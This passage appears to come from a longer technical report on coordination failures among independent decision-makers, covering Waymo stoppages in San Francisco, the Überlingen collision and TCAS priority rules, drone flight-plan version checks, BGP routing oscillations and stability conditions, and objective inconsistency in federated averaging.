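Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out and send this to its cars. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that cars in a marked region do not need to contact an assistant at a dark signal. Many cars had been sending versions of the same request, and the company can now answer it once for all of them. In the example, this would only have to prevent 30 of every 100 requests to stop the queue growing. It does not help cars that are stuck for other reasons.

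The company says it has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Cooper said Waymo now keeps a line of communication open during large events.

These measures are difficult to judge from outside. In January, Waymo's lawyer told the commission that even the number of stoppages was a trade secret, but the company published it three weeks later. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance notes that Waymo still had not disclosed the number of requests, the response times, the number of cars that waited at dark signals, or the average and longest stoppage. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. The city cannot see where the stoppages took place, so it cannot check whether they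 clustered near fire stations or bus routes.

### Miami Beach and the Fourth of July

Some later incidents look similar but may have other causes. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video of two Waymo cars facing each other at a junction in Miami Beach, neither moving until one turns right. The cars may have been deadlocked, each giving way to the other, or both may have been waiting for an assistant. The video does not show which, its date is unknown, and Waymo did not immediately comment. Two cars would not overload the assistants, so the video is not evidence of another backlog unless many other cars needed help at the same time.

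The gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 has more in common with the power cut. More than 100,000 people came to see fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and the traffic afterwards trapped dozens of Waymo cars. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a line of them blocked a key connecting road in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Waymo confirmed that some cars had run out of battery but did not say how many. Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo for obstructing key roads, while the president of the Board of Supervisors said the stalled cars were only one part of a "stew of bad things".

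Waymo's cars later blocked one another again. According to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. That may have been reasonable for each car, because a broken-down vehicle in a traffic jam looks much like one that is about to move. Human drivers behind them made the same mistake at first and overtook only when they realised that the robotaxis weren't going to move.

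There is less evidence that the assistance service was overloaded. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman says that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. A backlog could have formed this way, but Waymo blamed extreme congestion and has not reported a surge in requests. Many people also lost phone service that night. If the cars lost their connections too, they could not have reached an assistant even if one was free.

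Cars with empty batteries had to wait for tow trucks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that the trucks got stuck in the same traffic and that some removals took three to four hours. A jam can drain a car's battery, and the dead car then prolongs the jam. A blackout marker or a quick answer from an assistant would not get such a car moving. Lurie has since asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars from blocking traffic lanes, share live data with the city and show in tests that their vehicles can cope with large events.

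## Conflicting instructions in the air: the Überlingen collision and drone flight plans

An airliner's crew can receive instructions from both an air traffic controller on the ground and a collision-avoidance unit on board. On the night of 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany, the crew of a Tupolev passenger jet received a controller's order to descend and then an automatic command to climb. They kept descending and hit a Boeing cargo jet whose crew was following an automatic command to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

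### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

The on-board unit is part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Germany's federal bureau of aircraft accident investigation explains how it works in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Each unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, bearing and altitude. It needs no equipment on the ground. Every second, it recalculates how long the two aircraft will take to reach their closest point. Above about 20,000 feet, it issues two kinds of message:

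- A *traffic advisory* ("traffic, traffic") comes about 48 seconds before the closest point. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
- A *resolution advisory* ("climb, climb" or "descend, descend") comes about 35 seconds before the closest point if the aircraft would still pass too close to each other. The pilot should start the manoeuvre within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

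The units exchange the direction of their resolution advisories through the transponders, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. They also avoid making the flight paths cross where possible, so the lower aircraft normally descends. The Tupolev and the Boeing were both flying at about 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was some 50 feet lower, so its crew received the advisory to descend.

TCAS therefore avoids the problem of two robots that swerve to the same side. It selects a joint action, but each crew hears only its own half. The controller has no part in the exchange. In 2002, the function that automatically reports advisories to the ground was not yet active, so a controller learned of an advisory only if a crew mentioned it by radio.

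### The last 50 seconds

The Tupolev was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. Switzerland managed this part of German airspace, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The BFU reconstructed the following events from flight recorders, radio and radar recordings, and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Time (UTC) | Nautical miles apart | Event |
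|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Both units issue a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | As he finishes, the Tupolev crew push the nose down. At the same moment, their unit issues "climb, climb" and the Boeing's unit issues "descend, descend". |
| 21:34:59 | 6.5 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
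| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it. |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | The Boeing's unit issues "increase descent", and its crew comply. |
| 21:35:13 | 3.7 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the traffic is to their right at 36,000 feet. It is to their left and already lower. |
| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear them. |
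| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | The Tupolev's unit issues "increase climb". |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller thought he had solved the problem when he saw the Tupolev start to descend. He turned to another workstation to deal with a delayed Airbus, whose crew called him on a different frequency just as the Boeing crew made their report. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. The crews could not judge each other's altitude or course by eye in the dark.

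### Two plans that would each have worked

| | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's plan | descend | stay level |
| TCAS plan | climb | descend |
| What the crews did | descend | descend |

Either plan would probably have prevented the collision. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first pair of advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also believes that the controller's order, although late, would have been enough if TCAS had not reacted. But each crew carried out its part of a different plan, like the two robots that both went left.

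The Boeing crew contributed to the collision by following their advisory, although the BFU finds that they reacted correctly. In a dissenting statement that the BFU published with the report, Russia argued that the Boeing crew were on the same frequency, heard the orders to the Tupolev and had a real chance to avoid the collision. To do so, the captain would have had to realise that the orders concerned the aircraft on his display. He was also flying alone for the first 14 seconds after the advisory, because the copilot had left his seat. If he had climbed while the Tupolev crew belatedly obeyed their own advisory, both aircraft would have been climbing.

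### Who had priority?

The Tupolev crew needed a rule for choosing between the controller and TCAS. The BFU found several relevant documents, which did not agree.

| Document | Guidance to pilots |
|---|---|
| Flight procedures of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to decide how to resolve a conflict. |
| ICAO's technical annex on collision avoidance | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. |
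| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with a controller's clearance. |
| Tupolev operations manual | Looking out and obeying the controller are the most important ways to avoid a collision. Manoeuvring against an advisory is prohibited. |

A leaflet from the European aviation authorities did address the conflict directly and told pilots to follow the advisory, but it had no legal force for either aircraft. Under their own manual, the Tupolev crew could not comply with everything, since descending broke the prohibition and climbing disobeyed the controller.

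The BFU argues that TCAS can work only if crews follow every resolution advisory without delay. An advisory comes when other ways of separating the aircraft have failed, and crews may have no time to check it with anybody. The BFU therefore lists among the causes that the crew manoeuvred against the advisory and that the rules about advisories were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

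A perfect reasoner in the Tupolev's cockpit would probably have climbed. It would have known that the Boeing had very likely received the opposite advisory, and the Tupolev was still descending at less than 200 feet per minute when its own advisory came. The crew had studied TCAS in theory but had never practised with it in a simulator and, according to their airline, had never dealt with a TCAS event in flight.

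Russia also points to the controller's mistake about the Boeing's position. He told the crew to look for traffic above and to the right, which may have discouraged them from climbing. But he made this mistake about 17 seconds after the first command to climb, so it can explain only why the crew didn't change their minds later.

### The faults on the ground

Überlingen is an imperfect example of a system that failed while every part worked. Technicians in Zurich were rearranging the airspace sectors that night and had put the radar system into a fallback mode. This mode switched off a visual warning that would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't know it was off. An audible alert still sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room noticed it.

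The technicians had also disconnected the main telephone lines to neighbouring control centres, and the backup system had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried and failed 11 times to call Zurich. Meanwhile, the Zurich controller was losing time trying to telephone an airport about the delayed Airbus.

A second controller was on duty but had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Zurich's written rules allowed one controller to work alone only if the radar and communications systems were working properly and the visual warning was on. The centre did not meet these conditions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, drew the most criticism and accepted that it had not managed training and safety properly.

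The replacement test also implicates the controller. The Tupolev crew first called him when the aircraft were 64 nautical miles apart, and a perfect reasoner in his place might have noticed then that both were at the same altitude. If he had ordered the descent by 21:33:49, one minute before he did, the aircraft would have stayed the required distance apart. The BFU considers the fallback radar good enough for safe operation and three aircraft manageable in general, but it concludes that he could not safely do all the jobs he had that night.

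These faults explain why the aircraft came so close, but not why TCAS failed to separate them, because TCAS is meant to prevent a collision after somebody on the ground has made a mistake. The missing priority rule and the Tupolev crew's decision matter more in explaining that failure.

### Giving the advisory priority

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after them. It allowed an exception if complying would be too dangerous. In 2004, it added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. An EU regulation of December 2011, listed in *TCAS II version 7.1*, sets common operating procedures for airborne collision avoidance.

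A fixed priority does not depend on a message getting through. ICAO already had a rule that controllers should not redirect an aircraft after its crew report an advisory, but the Zurich controller never heard the report. If everybody knows in advance that the advisory overrides the controller, the crew can follow it before telling him. The BFU also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically, which would reduce the risk of contrary orders.

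Eurocontrol's simulation suggests that the priority rule would have prevented this collision, but the rule helps only if crews follow it. In June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. A summary of the Swiss investigation posted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013) attributes the incident partly to a crew that followed its advisories at first but then obeyed the controller. The controller had also given a clearance that brought the aircraft dangerously close.

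### Reversing the advisory

TCAS can also respond to a crew that moves the wrong way. The version on both aircraft, 7.0, could reverse the advisories, so that the Boeing would climb and the Tupolev would descend. It issued a reversal only if all of these conditions held:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction.
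- The predicted gap at the closest point was more than 100 feet and larger than it would be without a reversal.

The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust TCAS less. The first two conditions left about 23 seconds for a reversal at Überlingen. But because both aircraft were descending at similar rates, they stayed less than 100 feet apart in altitude, and the units never reversed their advisories.

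Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. When Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with the change, TCAS issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had followed it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, version 7.1 added reversal logic for such "vertical chases", including those that begin when one crew manoeuvres against its advisory.

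MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) describes a second change. Some pilots respond in the wrong direction to the command "adjust vertical speed, adjust", so the new version replaces it with "level off, level off".

Reversal can work even when one crew disobeys, because the units adapt the plan to what that crew is doing. The other crew must still respond quickly and may have to turn a descent into a climb within seconds. Rosenkrans (2009), in *Separation Anxiety*, notes that TCAS allowed only one reversal. If the disobedient crew changed their minds after that reversal, the aircraft could end up moving in the same direction again.

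Both of Eurocontrol's findings concern a single encounter. They are good evidence that either remedy could have saved these two aircraft, but they do not show how much either reduces the risk of collisions in general.

### How drone operators coordinate their plans

TCAS intervenes less than a minute before a possible collision, but drone operators can often find conflicts before take-off, even if they compete and use different software. Each operator has a service supplier, a company that plans flights and exchanges data with other suppliers. The standards organisation ASTM sets common rules for these exchanges in F3548-21 (ASTM, 2021).

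A flight plan describes blocks of airspace and the times when the drone may occupy them. The suppliers keep the details and register a short reference with a shared discovery service. *Permissioned Blockchain in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) explains that this lets suppliers find one another's plans without the service storing the flight data.

Every registered plan has a version number, which changes whenever the plan does. To register a new plan, a supplier goes through four steps:

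1. It asks the discovery service which plans overlap with the airspace and times it wants.
2. It gets the details and current version number of each plan from the supplier responsible for it.
3. It checks for conflicts and changes its own plan if necessary.
4. It submits the plan with the version numbers it has collected. The service refuses the plan if the current number of any overlapping plan is missing.

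InterUSS, an open-source project, tests this check by registering one plan and then submitting an overlapping plan without the first one's number. The service must refuse the second plan and return a list of the plans that conflict with it.

### Two operators file at once

Suppose supplier A wants the airspace over a park from 10:00 to 10:10, and supplier B wants the same airspace from 10:05 to 10:15. Both ask the discovery service at 9:00:00 and find no other plans. The version numbers in this example are simplified.

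| Time | What happens | Registered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:01 | A submits its plan with no version numbers, because it has found no overlapping plans. The service accepts it. | A, 10:00–10:10, version 41 |
| 9:00:02 | B also submits its plan with no version numbers. The service refuses it and names A's plan. | A, 10:00–10:10, version 41 |
| 9:00:03 | B gets A's plan and moves its own start to 10:10. | A, 10:00–10:10, version 41 |
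| 9:00:04 | A extends its flight by two minutes. | A, 10:00–10:12, version 42 |
| 9:00:05 | B submits its new plan with version number 41. The service refuses it again. | A, 10:00–10:12, version 42 |
| 9:00:06 | B gets version 42, moves its start to 10:12 and resubmits. The service accepts the plan. | A, 10:00–10:12, version 42; B, 10:12–10:22, version 1 |

Without the check, both suppliers could have registered their first plans, because both had seen an empty park. Each would have acted sensibly on information that was a second or two out of date. A supplier can still plan with old information, but the check prevents that plan from taking effect.

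B had to try three times, and in busy airspace it might have to try more often. This is less serious than the livelock of two robots that keep stepping aside, because each refusal in the example happened only after A had registered or changed a plan, so somebody always makes progress, though it may not be B. F3548-21 gives each plan a priority. Between flights of equal priority, the first supplier to register normally gets the airspace, but a supplier may register a more urgent flight even if it conflicts with a less urgent one already registered. While the standard was still being drafted, the drone delivery company Wing (2020) wrote that negotiation between suppliers over airspace would come later.

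Comparing flight plans in pairs is enough to find every conflict, unlike comparing the three robots' verdicts in pairs. If no two plans put aircraft in the same airspace at the same time, no larger group of plans does either.

### What the version check misses

The version numbers show only that a supplier has obtained the other plans. The service relies on the supplier to compare them and avoid a conflict, so a supplier with faulty software could collect every number and still register a conflicting plan. *Permissioned Blockchain in Advanced Air Mobility* points out that the arrangement depends on suppliers behaving correctly.

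The check also misses aircraft without a registered plan. These may include crewed aircraft, which Wing also described integrating at a later step. A helicopter could fly through the park at 10:05 even though A's plan had passed every test.

A drone may also leave its planned airspace because of wind or a fault. The standard includes services that monitor whether flights keep to their plans, but these only detect deviations and do not move the drones apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) lists monitoring across several flights among the parts that still needed work.

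Another gap was how to tell whether a supplier is available. If A loses its connection after registering, B can learn from the discovery service that A has a plan, but cannot get the plan's details or current version number from A. Refusing B's plan is safe but may block the airspace unnecessarily, while accepting it risks a conflict with a drone that is already flying. If a drone loses its own connection, its supplier may not know where it is or be able to send it a new plan.

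In flight, drones need something closer to TCAS. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) describes three layers of protection: coordinating plans before take-off, keeping drones apart during flight, and avoiding a collision at the last moment. It reports that current designs recognise the middle layer but do not specify the radio channel, the message format or how recent the information must be. The layers will also need a clear order of priority, because a drone that swerves to avoid a collision may have to leave its registered airspace, and its operator's software should not order it back too early.

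### Status in 2026

ASTM's catalogue lists F3548-21 as an active standard (ASTM (2022) gives March 2022 as the date of its last update).

The standard does not itself oblige anyone to use the check, because each aviation authority decides whether to base its authorisations of suppliers on it. The FAA concluded from its field test that the standard should support coordination among several suppliers and operators, but that the services still had to be proven in real operations. By 2024, according to CANSO's *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived*, InterUSS offered a free discovery service and a set of tests that authorities could use to approve suppliers and monitor them continuously.

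It is less certain how well the system will cope with heavy traffic. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) calls scalability one of the most crucial questions as the numbers of suppliers, users and flights grow. ASTM also limits the standard's safety case to coordinating plans before flight, so each operator still has to show that its own flights are safe.

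## Internet routing among networks with private policies

Unlike drone operators, who compare flight plans before take-off, the companies that run the Internet's networks don't compare their routing policies. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) counts 75,160 such networks, and each network's operator decides independently how to send traffic to the others. Individually sensible choices can together cause some networks to keep changing routes for ever, or all of them to settle on routes nobody intended.

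### How a network picks a route

Networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours, which may add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on. Every announcement therefore lists the networks between the receiver and the destination, and each network rejects any path that already includes that network.

A network that receives several routes to one destination first compares their *local preference*, a number its operator assigns. If there is a tie, it chooses the path through the fewest networks, then applies further tie-breakers if needed. An operator can therefore prefer a long route that is cheaper or more reliable than a short one. The operator also decides which routes to announce to each neighbour. Non-disclosure agreements often protect these policies, so a network's local view consists mainly of the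 routes its neighbours currently announce.

### Three networks that never settle

Networks A, B and C are linked to one another, and each has a direct link to a destination, D. Each prefers to reach D through the next network instead of directly: A prefers A–B–D to A–D, B prefers B–C–D to B–D, and C prefers C–A–D to C–D. They accept no other paths. This is a simplified form of BAD GADGET, an example from *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002).

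A can go through B only while B uses its own direct link. In a stable outcome, A would therefore use an indirect route exactly when B used a direct one. The same holds for B and C, and for C and A, so direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around the ring. Four networks can alternate this way, but three cannot. If A's route is direct, C's must be indirect, so B's must be direct, which would make A's indirect.

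The networks therefore keep changing their routes:

| Step | A | B | C | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | via B | direct | direct | B switches to the route via C |
| 2 | via B | via C | direct | A loses its route via B and goes direct |
| 3 | direct | via C | direct | C switches to the route via A |
| 4 | direct | via C | via A | B loses its route via C and goes direct |
| 5 | direct | direct | via A | A switches to the route via B |
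| 6 | via B | direct | via A | C loses its route via A and goes direct |

After step 6, the networks are back at step 1. Exactly one network has a reason to change at each step, so deciding in a different order would not help. The only other combinations are all networks using direct routes and all using indirect routes, and neither is stable.

A perfect reasoner in A's place, with A's preferences, would probably make the same changes. It would see B's route appear and disappear, just as it would if B had an unreliable link. A could end the cycle by always using its direct link, since B would then keep using its own direct link and C would go through A. But A would have to leave its preferred route unused indefinitely, without access to the policies that make this necessary.

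The network operators also want different things, so the problem is partly a conflict of interest. They could bargain over who gives way, but they would first have to discover that their policies conflict.

### Two networks with two stable outcomes

If there are only two networks, A and B, and each prefers to go through the other, they can settle in two ways. Either A uses its direct link and B goes through A, or the reverse. Neither network will then change its route. The outcome depends on chance differences in timing, such as whose announcement arrives first.

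The two networks may also take a while to settle on routes. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) describes what happens if both start with direct routes and always update at the same moment. Each switches to the indirect route through the other, finds that the other's direct route is gone, and switches back, like two robots that keep stepping aside for each other. The oscillation ends once one network updates before the other.

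### The stable paths problem

Griffin and colleagues generalise these examples. In their *stable paths problem*, each network u has a list of permitted paths to one destination and ranks them. An assignment π gives each network a path π(u), which may be empty if the network has no route. If a neighbour v uses the path π(v), then u can use the link to v followed by π(v), provided that this path is on u's list. The assignment is stable if every network already has the best path available to it:

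π(u) = the highest-ranked permitted path of the form (u, v)π(v), over all neighbours v

The problem is to find a stable assignment of routes, in which no network can get a better route by switching alone. In this way, a stable assignment resembles the person-by-person optimal plans of team theory. It may not be the best assignment for the Internet as a whole.

Someone who knew every network's policy could quickly check whether a given assignment was stable. But Griffin and colleagues prove that deciding whether any stable assignment exists is NP-complete, so known methods can take exponentially long.

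The proof turns a logic puzzle into a routing system. A pair of networks with two stable outcomes represents each true-or-false variable. Each condition gets its own copy of a simplified BAD GADGET, which can settle only if the condition is met. The system therefore has a stable assignment if and only if the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether such a puzzle has one is a standard NP-complete problem.

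### Dispute wheels

There is a simpler condition that guarantees stability. A *dispute wheel* is a circle of networks, u₀ to uₖ₋₁, with conflicting preferences. Each network uᵢ has a path Qᵢ to the destination, called a spoke, and a path Rᵢ to the next network in the circle, which forms part of the rim. The network permits both its own spoke and the path that follows the rim and then the next network's spoke, and it ranks the second path at least as high:

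rank of RᵢQᵢ₊₁ ≥ rank of Qᵢ

The ring of A, B and C is a dispute wheel whose spokes are the direct links. In larger wheels, a spoke or a section of the rim can run through many networks.

If a system has no dispute wheel, it has exactly one stable assignment. An idealised version of BGP reaches this assignment whatever the order of the messages, as long as each message is eventually processed. The system also remains stable if links fail, because removing links cannot create a wheel.

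To prove that a stable assignment exists, Griffin and colleagues build one outwards from the destination. At each step, they look for a network whose best remaining path leads straight into the settled part, and they fix that path. If they can't find one, every network that could connect directly prefers to go through another unsettled network. Following these preferences from network to network eventually leads back to one already visited, which completes a dispute wheel.

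A system with a dispute wheel can still have a stable assignment. The two networks that prefer each other's routes form a wheel and have two stable assignments. The NAUGHTY GADGET example has a wheel and only one stable assignment, but BGP can oscillate for an arbitrarily long time before reaching it. BAD BACKUP also has a wheel and a stable assignment, but it turns into BAD GADGET if one particular link fails.

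Networks that always chose the cheapest path, by a shared measure with positive costs, could not form a wheel. Each network in a wheel would need

cost(Rᵢ) + cost(Qᵢ₊₁) ≤ cost(Qᵢ)

Adding these inequalities around the wheel cancels the spokes, just as the robots' positions cancel around a loop of consistent map measurements. The total cost of the rim would have to be zero or less, which is impossible. But ranking routes by cost would force operators to give up their own policies.

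### Rules that each network can follow alone

Checking for dispute wheels requires knowing every network's policies. Gao and Rexford expect many operators to refuse to reveal theirs or to let a shared register go out of date. Even with a complete register, the check would have to account for link failures and policy changes. Gao and Rexford therefore restrict which policies a network may use, based on its business relationships. A *customer* pays a *provider* for access to the rest of the Internet. Two *peers* exchange traffic between their own customers without charge.

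The *Gao–Rexford conditions* are:

- A network prefers any route it learned from a customer to any route it learned from a peer or provider.
- It announces its own routes and its customers' routes to everyone, but it announces routes from peers and providers only to its customers.
- No network is its own provider, directly or through a chain of other providers.

An operator can follow the first two rules without coordinating with other operators, and has a financial reason to do so. Sending traffic through a customer costs it nothing, and the second rule keeps it from carrying traffic between its providers and peers for free. The operator can still rank its customers' routes in any order, and do the same with the routes from peers and providers.

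The third condition depends on every network's contracts, but it fits normal business practice, since a national carrier is unlikely to buy Internet access from a local one. A register could check it quickly from a list of who buys from whom, without needing to see any routing policies. Researchers can infer many of these relationships from public routing data.

Suppose D is a customer of A, B and C. Under the first condition, A can prefer the route through B to its direct route only if B is also A's customer. Similarly, B can prefer the route through C only if C is B's customer, and C can prefer the route through A only if A is C's customer. If all three held these preferences, A would be its own indirect provider, which the third condition forbids. At least one of the three must therefore prefer its direct link, and the others can then settle on stable routes.

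Gao and Rexford prove that the conditions work for any number of networks by going through them in two passes:

1. Start with the destination's network and work upwards from customers to providers. By the time a network chooses, all its customers have settled. If any of them announces a route, the network takes the best one, and no route from a peer or provider can tempt it away.
2. Work downwards from providers to customers through the networks that still have no route. Each network's providers have now settled. Its peers announce only their own and their customers' routes, which settled in the first pass.

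Real networks do not update in this order, but they reach the same result. The first network in the sequence settles once it has updated, then the second settles after its next update, and so on. The proof also holds if any network or link fails.

This requires much less disclosure than the method for robots that plan from different observations. An operator needs to know only its own network's relationship with each neighbour. But the method limits which routes an operator may prefer. For example, an operator may not prefer a peer's faster route to a customer's slower one. Gao and Rexford do allow peer and customer routes to have equal preference if the groups of networks that peer with each other also fit into a hierarchy.

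### Stuck on the backup link

Some customers ask their providers to break the preference rule. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes a customer with a main provider, P, and a backup provider, B. B buys Internet access from a carrier, C, which is a peer of P. The customer asks B to use the backup link only if there is no other route, so B gives that link a low preference. Traffic from B normally reaches the customer through C and P.

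When the main link fails, B switches to the backup link and announces this route to C, which passes it on to P. The customer wanted this, but after the main link is repaired, traffic from B and C keeps using the backup. P announces the main route to C again, but C prefers the route from its own customer, B. C announces only the route it is using, so B never receives the main route.

This is the two-network example with longer paths. B and C each prefer to route through the other. Both outcomes are stable, but the customer intended only one of them. To restore the intended outcome, the customer must cut its backup connection to B while that connection is carrying traffic. C then switches to the route through P and announces it to B, and the customer can reconnect to B.

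Recovery is harder with two backup providers. In one of Griffin and Huston's examples, cutting the backup connection in use only moves the traffic to the other backup. The customer must cut both at the same time, although only one is carrying traffic. A perfect reasoner in the customer's place could see traffic arriving on the wrong link but would need to know distant networks' policies to work out why. Griffin and Huston write that such policies "may look completely rational locally". They give worked examples but do not count real cases, so it is unclear how often networks get stuck this way.

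Gao and Rexford's guideline for backup links would prevent the problem in the first example. It requires every network to give the lowest preference to any route that includes a backup link, so C would return to the route through P after the repair. But C can't recognise a distant backup link unless B labels the route, and C must then act on the label. Networks can therefore no longer ensure stability by each following rules independently.

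### How closely networks follow the rules

Kastanakis and colleagues compared the preferences set on real routers with a strict order in which customers rank above peers and peers above providers. On average, 83% of a network's routes fitted this order, compared with over 99% in a similar study from 2003. Individual networks ranged from 39% to 99%. The sample included only ten networks. The researchers found 76 with public servers for querying their routers, but 52 of these were offline and 14 did not show the preferences.

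The decline is less alarming than it looks, because the test is stricter than Gao and Rexford's first rule. Swisscom scored only 44%, mainly because it gave peers and providers the same preference, which the rule allows. Comcast gave customers and peers the same preference, which breaks the basic rule, but the relaxed version allows it if peering is suitably hierarchical. Even a real violation can cause instability only if it forms a dispute wheel with other networks' policies.

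Kastanakis and colleagues also examined the published policies of 32 networks. In 26 of them, every preference fitted the expected order, and in the other six at least 83% did. Published policies may not match what the routers do, so the direct measurements are better evidence despite their small sample.

The Internet has also become less hierarchical. Links between peers rose from 19% of all known links in 2003 to 69% in 2023. This shift does not weaken the basic guarantee, which allows any two networks to be peers, but it probably makes the relaxed version riskier, because that version depends on how peers are grouped.

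The rules also describe real routing only roughly. Kirci, Torsiello and Vanbever (2024) used generated networks to test methods of inferring policies, and concluded that the main weakness of existing models is their lack of detail. To add detail, they model the routers inside each network, which can choose different routes.

### Has the Internet oscillated?

There is little direct evidence that conflicting policies have caused lasting oscillations. In 2001, Gao and Rexford thought that ordinary business practice might explain why routing had not yet failed in this way. A year later, Griffin and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability seen on the Internet. This is hard to establish because networks keep their policies private, and observers cannot identify the cause from route changes alone.

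*BGP Vortex* (Stöger et al., 2026) reports that 21 of the 30 largest networks support policies that can break the stability rules and let routes oscillate indefinitely. Stöger and his colleagues analysed public data and ran laboratory tests, but did not observe an Internet outage caused by such oscillation.

Some network operators consider the danger manageable. On the operators' mailing list NANOG, Job (2025) suggests setting an existing timer so that routers wait a second or two between updates. Another participant, Martin, briefly checked public data for three large networks and found that routes rarely used the risky combination of policies. This makes accidents seem less likely, but an attacker could choose the combination deliberately.

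A timer could prevent a flood of updates from overloading routers, but the networks would still never settle on stable routes. Griffin and colleagues made the same objection in 2002 to route flap damping, which suppresses routes that change too often. Damping only slows an oscillation and does not give operators enough information to find its source. Stöger and colleagues instead propose checking policies against the Gao–Rexford rules before networks accept them. This would remove the cause, but some customers would lose the backup arrangements they asked for unless their providers adopted labels that other networks also respected.

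## Federated learning that settles on the wrong objective

In federated learning, participants train one shared model on data they keep private. The training can converge smoothly on a model that is best for a goal none of them chose. This failure lacks the warning sign seen in networks with conflicting private policies, which may keep changing routes forever.

### How federated averaging works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging or FedAvg, for phones that hold private photos and messages. The members, called clients, can also be hospitals or robots. Training runs in rounds:

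1. A server sends the current model to some or all of the clients.
2. Each client improves its copy by gradient descent on its own data. The gradient is the slope of the client's loss, a measure of the model's error. Each step moves the model downhill by the gradient times a number called the learning rate.
3. The clients send back their models but not their data.
4. The server averages the models, weighting each client by its number of training examples.

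If every client took a single step using all its data, a round would equal one step of gradient descent on the pooled data. But phones and robots often have slow or unreliable connections, so they take many steps in each round. With the extra steps, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds.

### Two clients and a wrong answer

Suppose the model is a single number, x. The first client's loss is (x − 0)²/2 and the second's is (x − 10)²/2. The clients have equal amounts of data, so the goal is to minimize the average of the two losses, which is lowest at x = 5. The learning rate is 0.1, so each step moves a client a tenth of the way to its own optimum. Each round lasts a fixed time, in which the first client's slow processor completes one step and the second client's completes ten.

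The first client returns 0.9x. The second client's distance from 10 shrinks to 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 of what it was, so it returns 10 − 0.349(10 − x), or 6.51 + 0.349x. The server averages the two:

new x = (0.9x + 6.51 + 0.349x)/2 = 3.26 + 0.624x

The model stops changing when x = 3.26 + 0.624x, so x = 3.26/0.376 = 8.67. Each round multiplies the distance from 8.67 by 0.624, so training converges there from any starting point. If it starts at 0, the model passes 5 in the second round and continues toward 8.67.

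A perfect reasoner in place of either client would return the same model, because its role is to reduce the loss on its own data until the round ends. It has no information about the other client's data or step count. The server also averages correctly. A perfect reasoner in the server's place might notice the problem if it received the step counts, but plain averaging does not use them.

### Which objective the clients are minimizing

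Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out what FedAvg minimizes when clients do unequal amounts of work. Let pᵢ be the weight client i should have, and τᵢ the number of steps it takes per round. With a small learning rate, the actual weight is

wᵢ = pᵢτᵢ / (p₁τ₁ + p₂τ₂ + …)

In the example, the weights become 1/11 and 10/11 instead of 1/2 each, so the model settles at 9.09. Wang and colleagues call this *objective inconsistency*. The larger learning rate of 0.1 gives 8.67 because the second client's steps get shorter as it nears 10.

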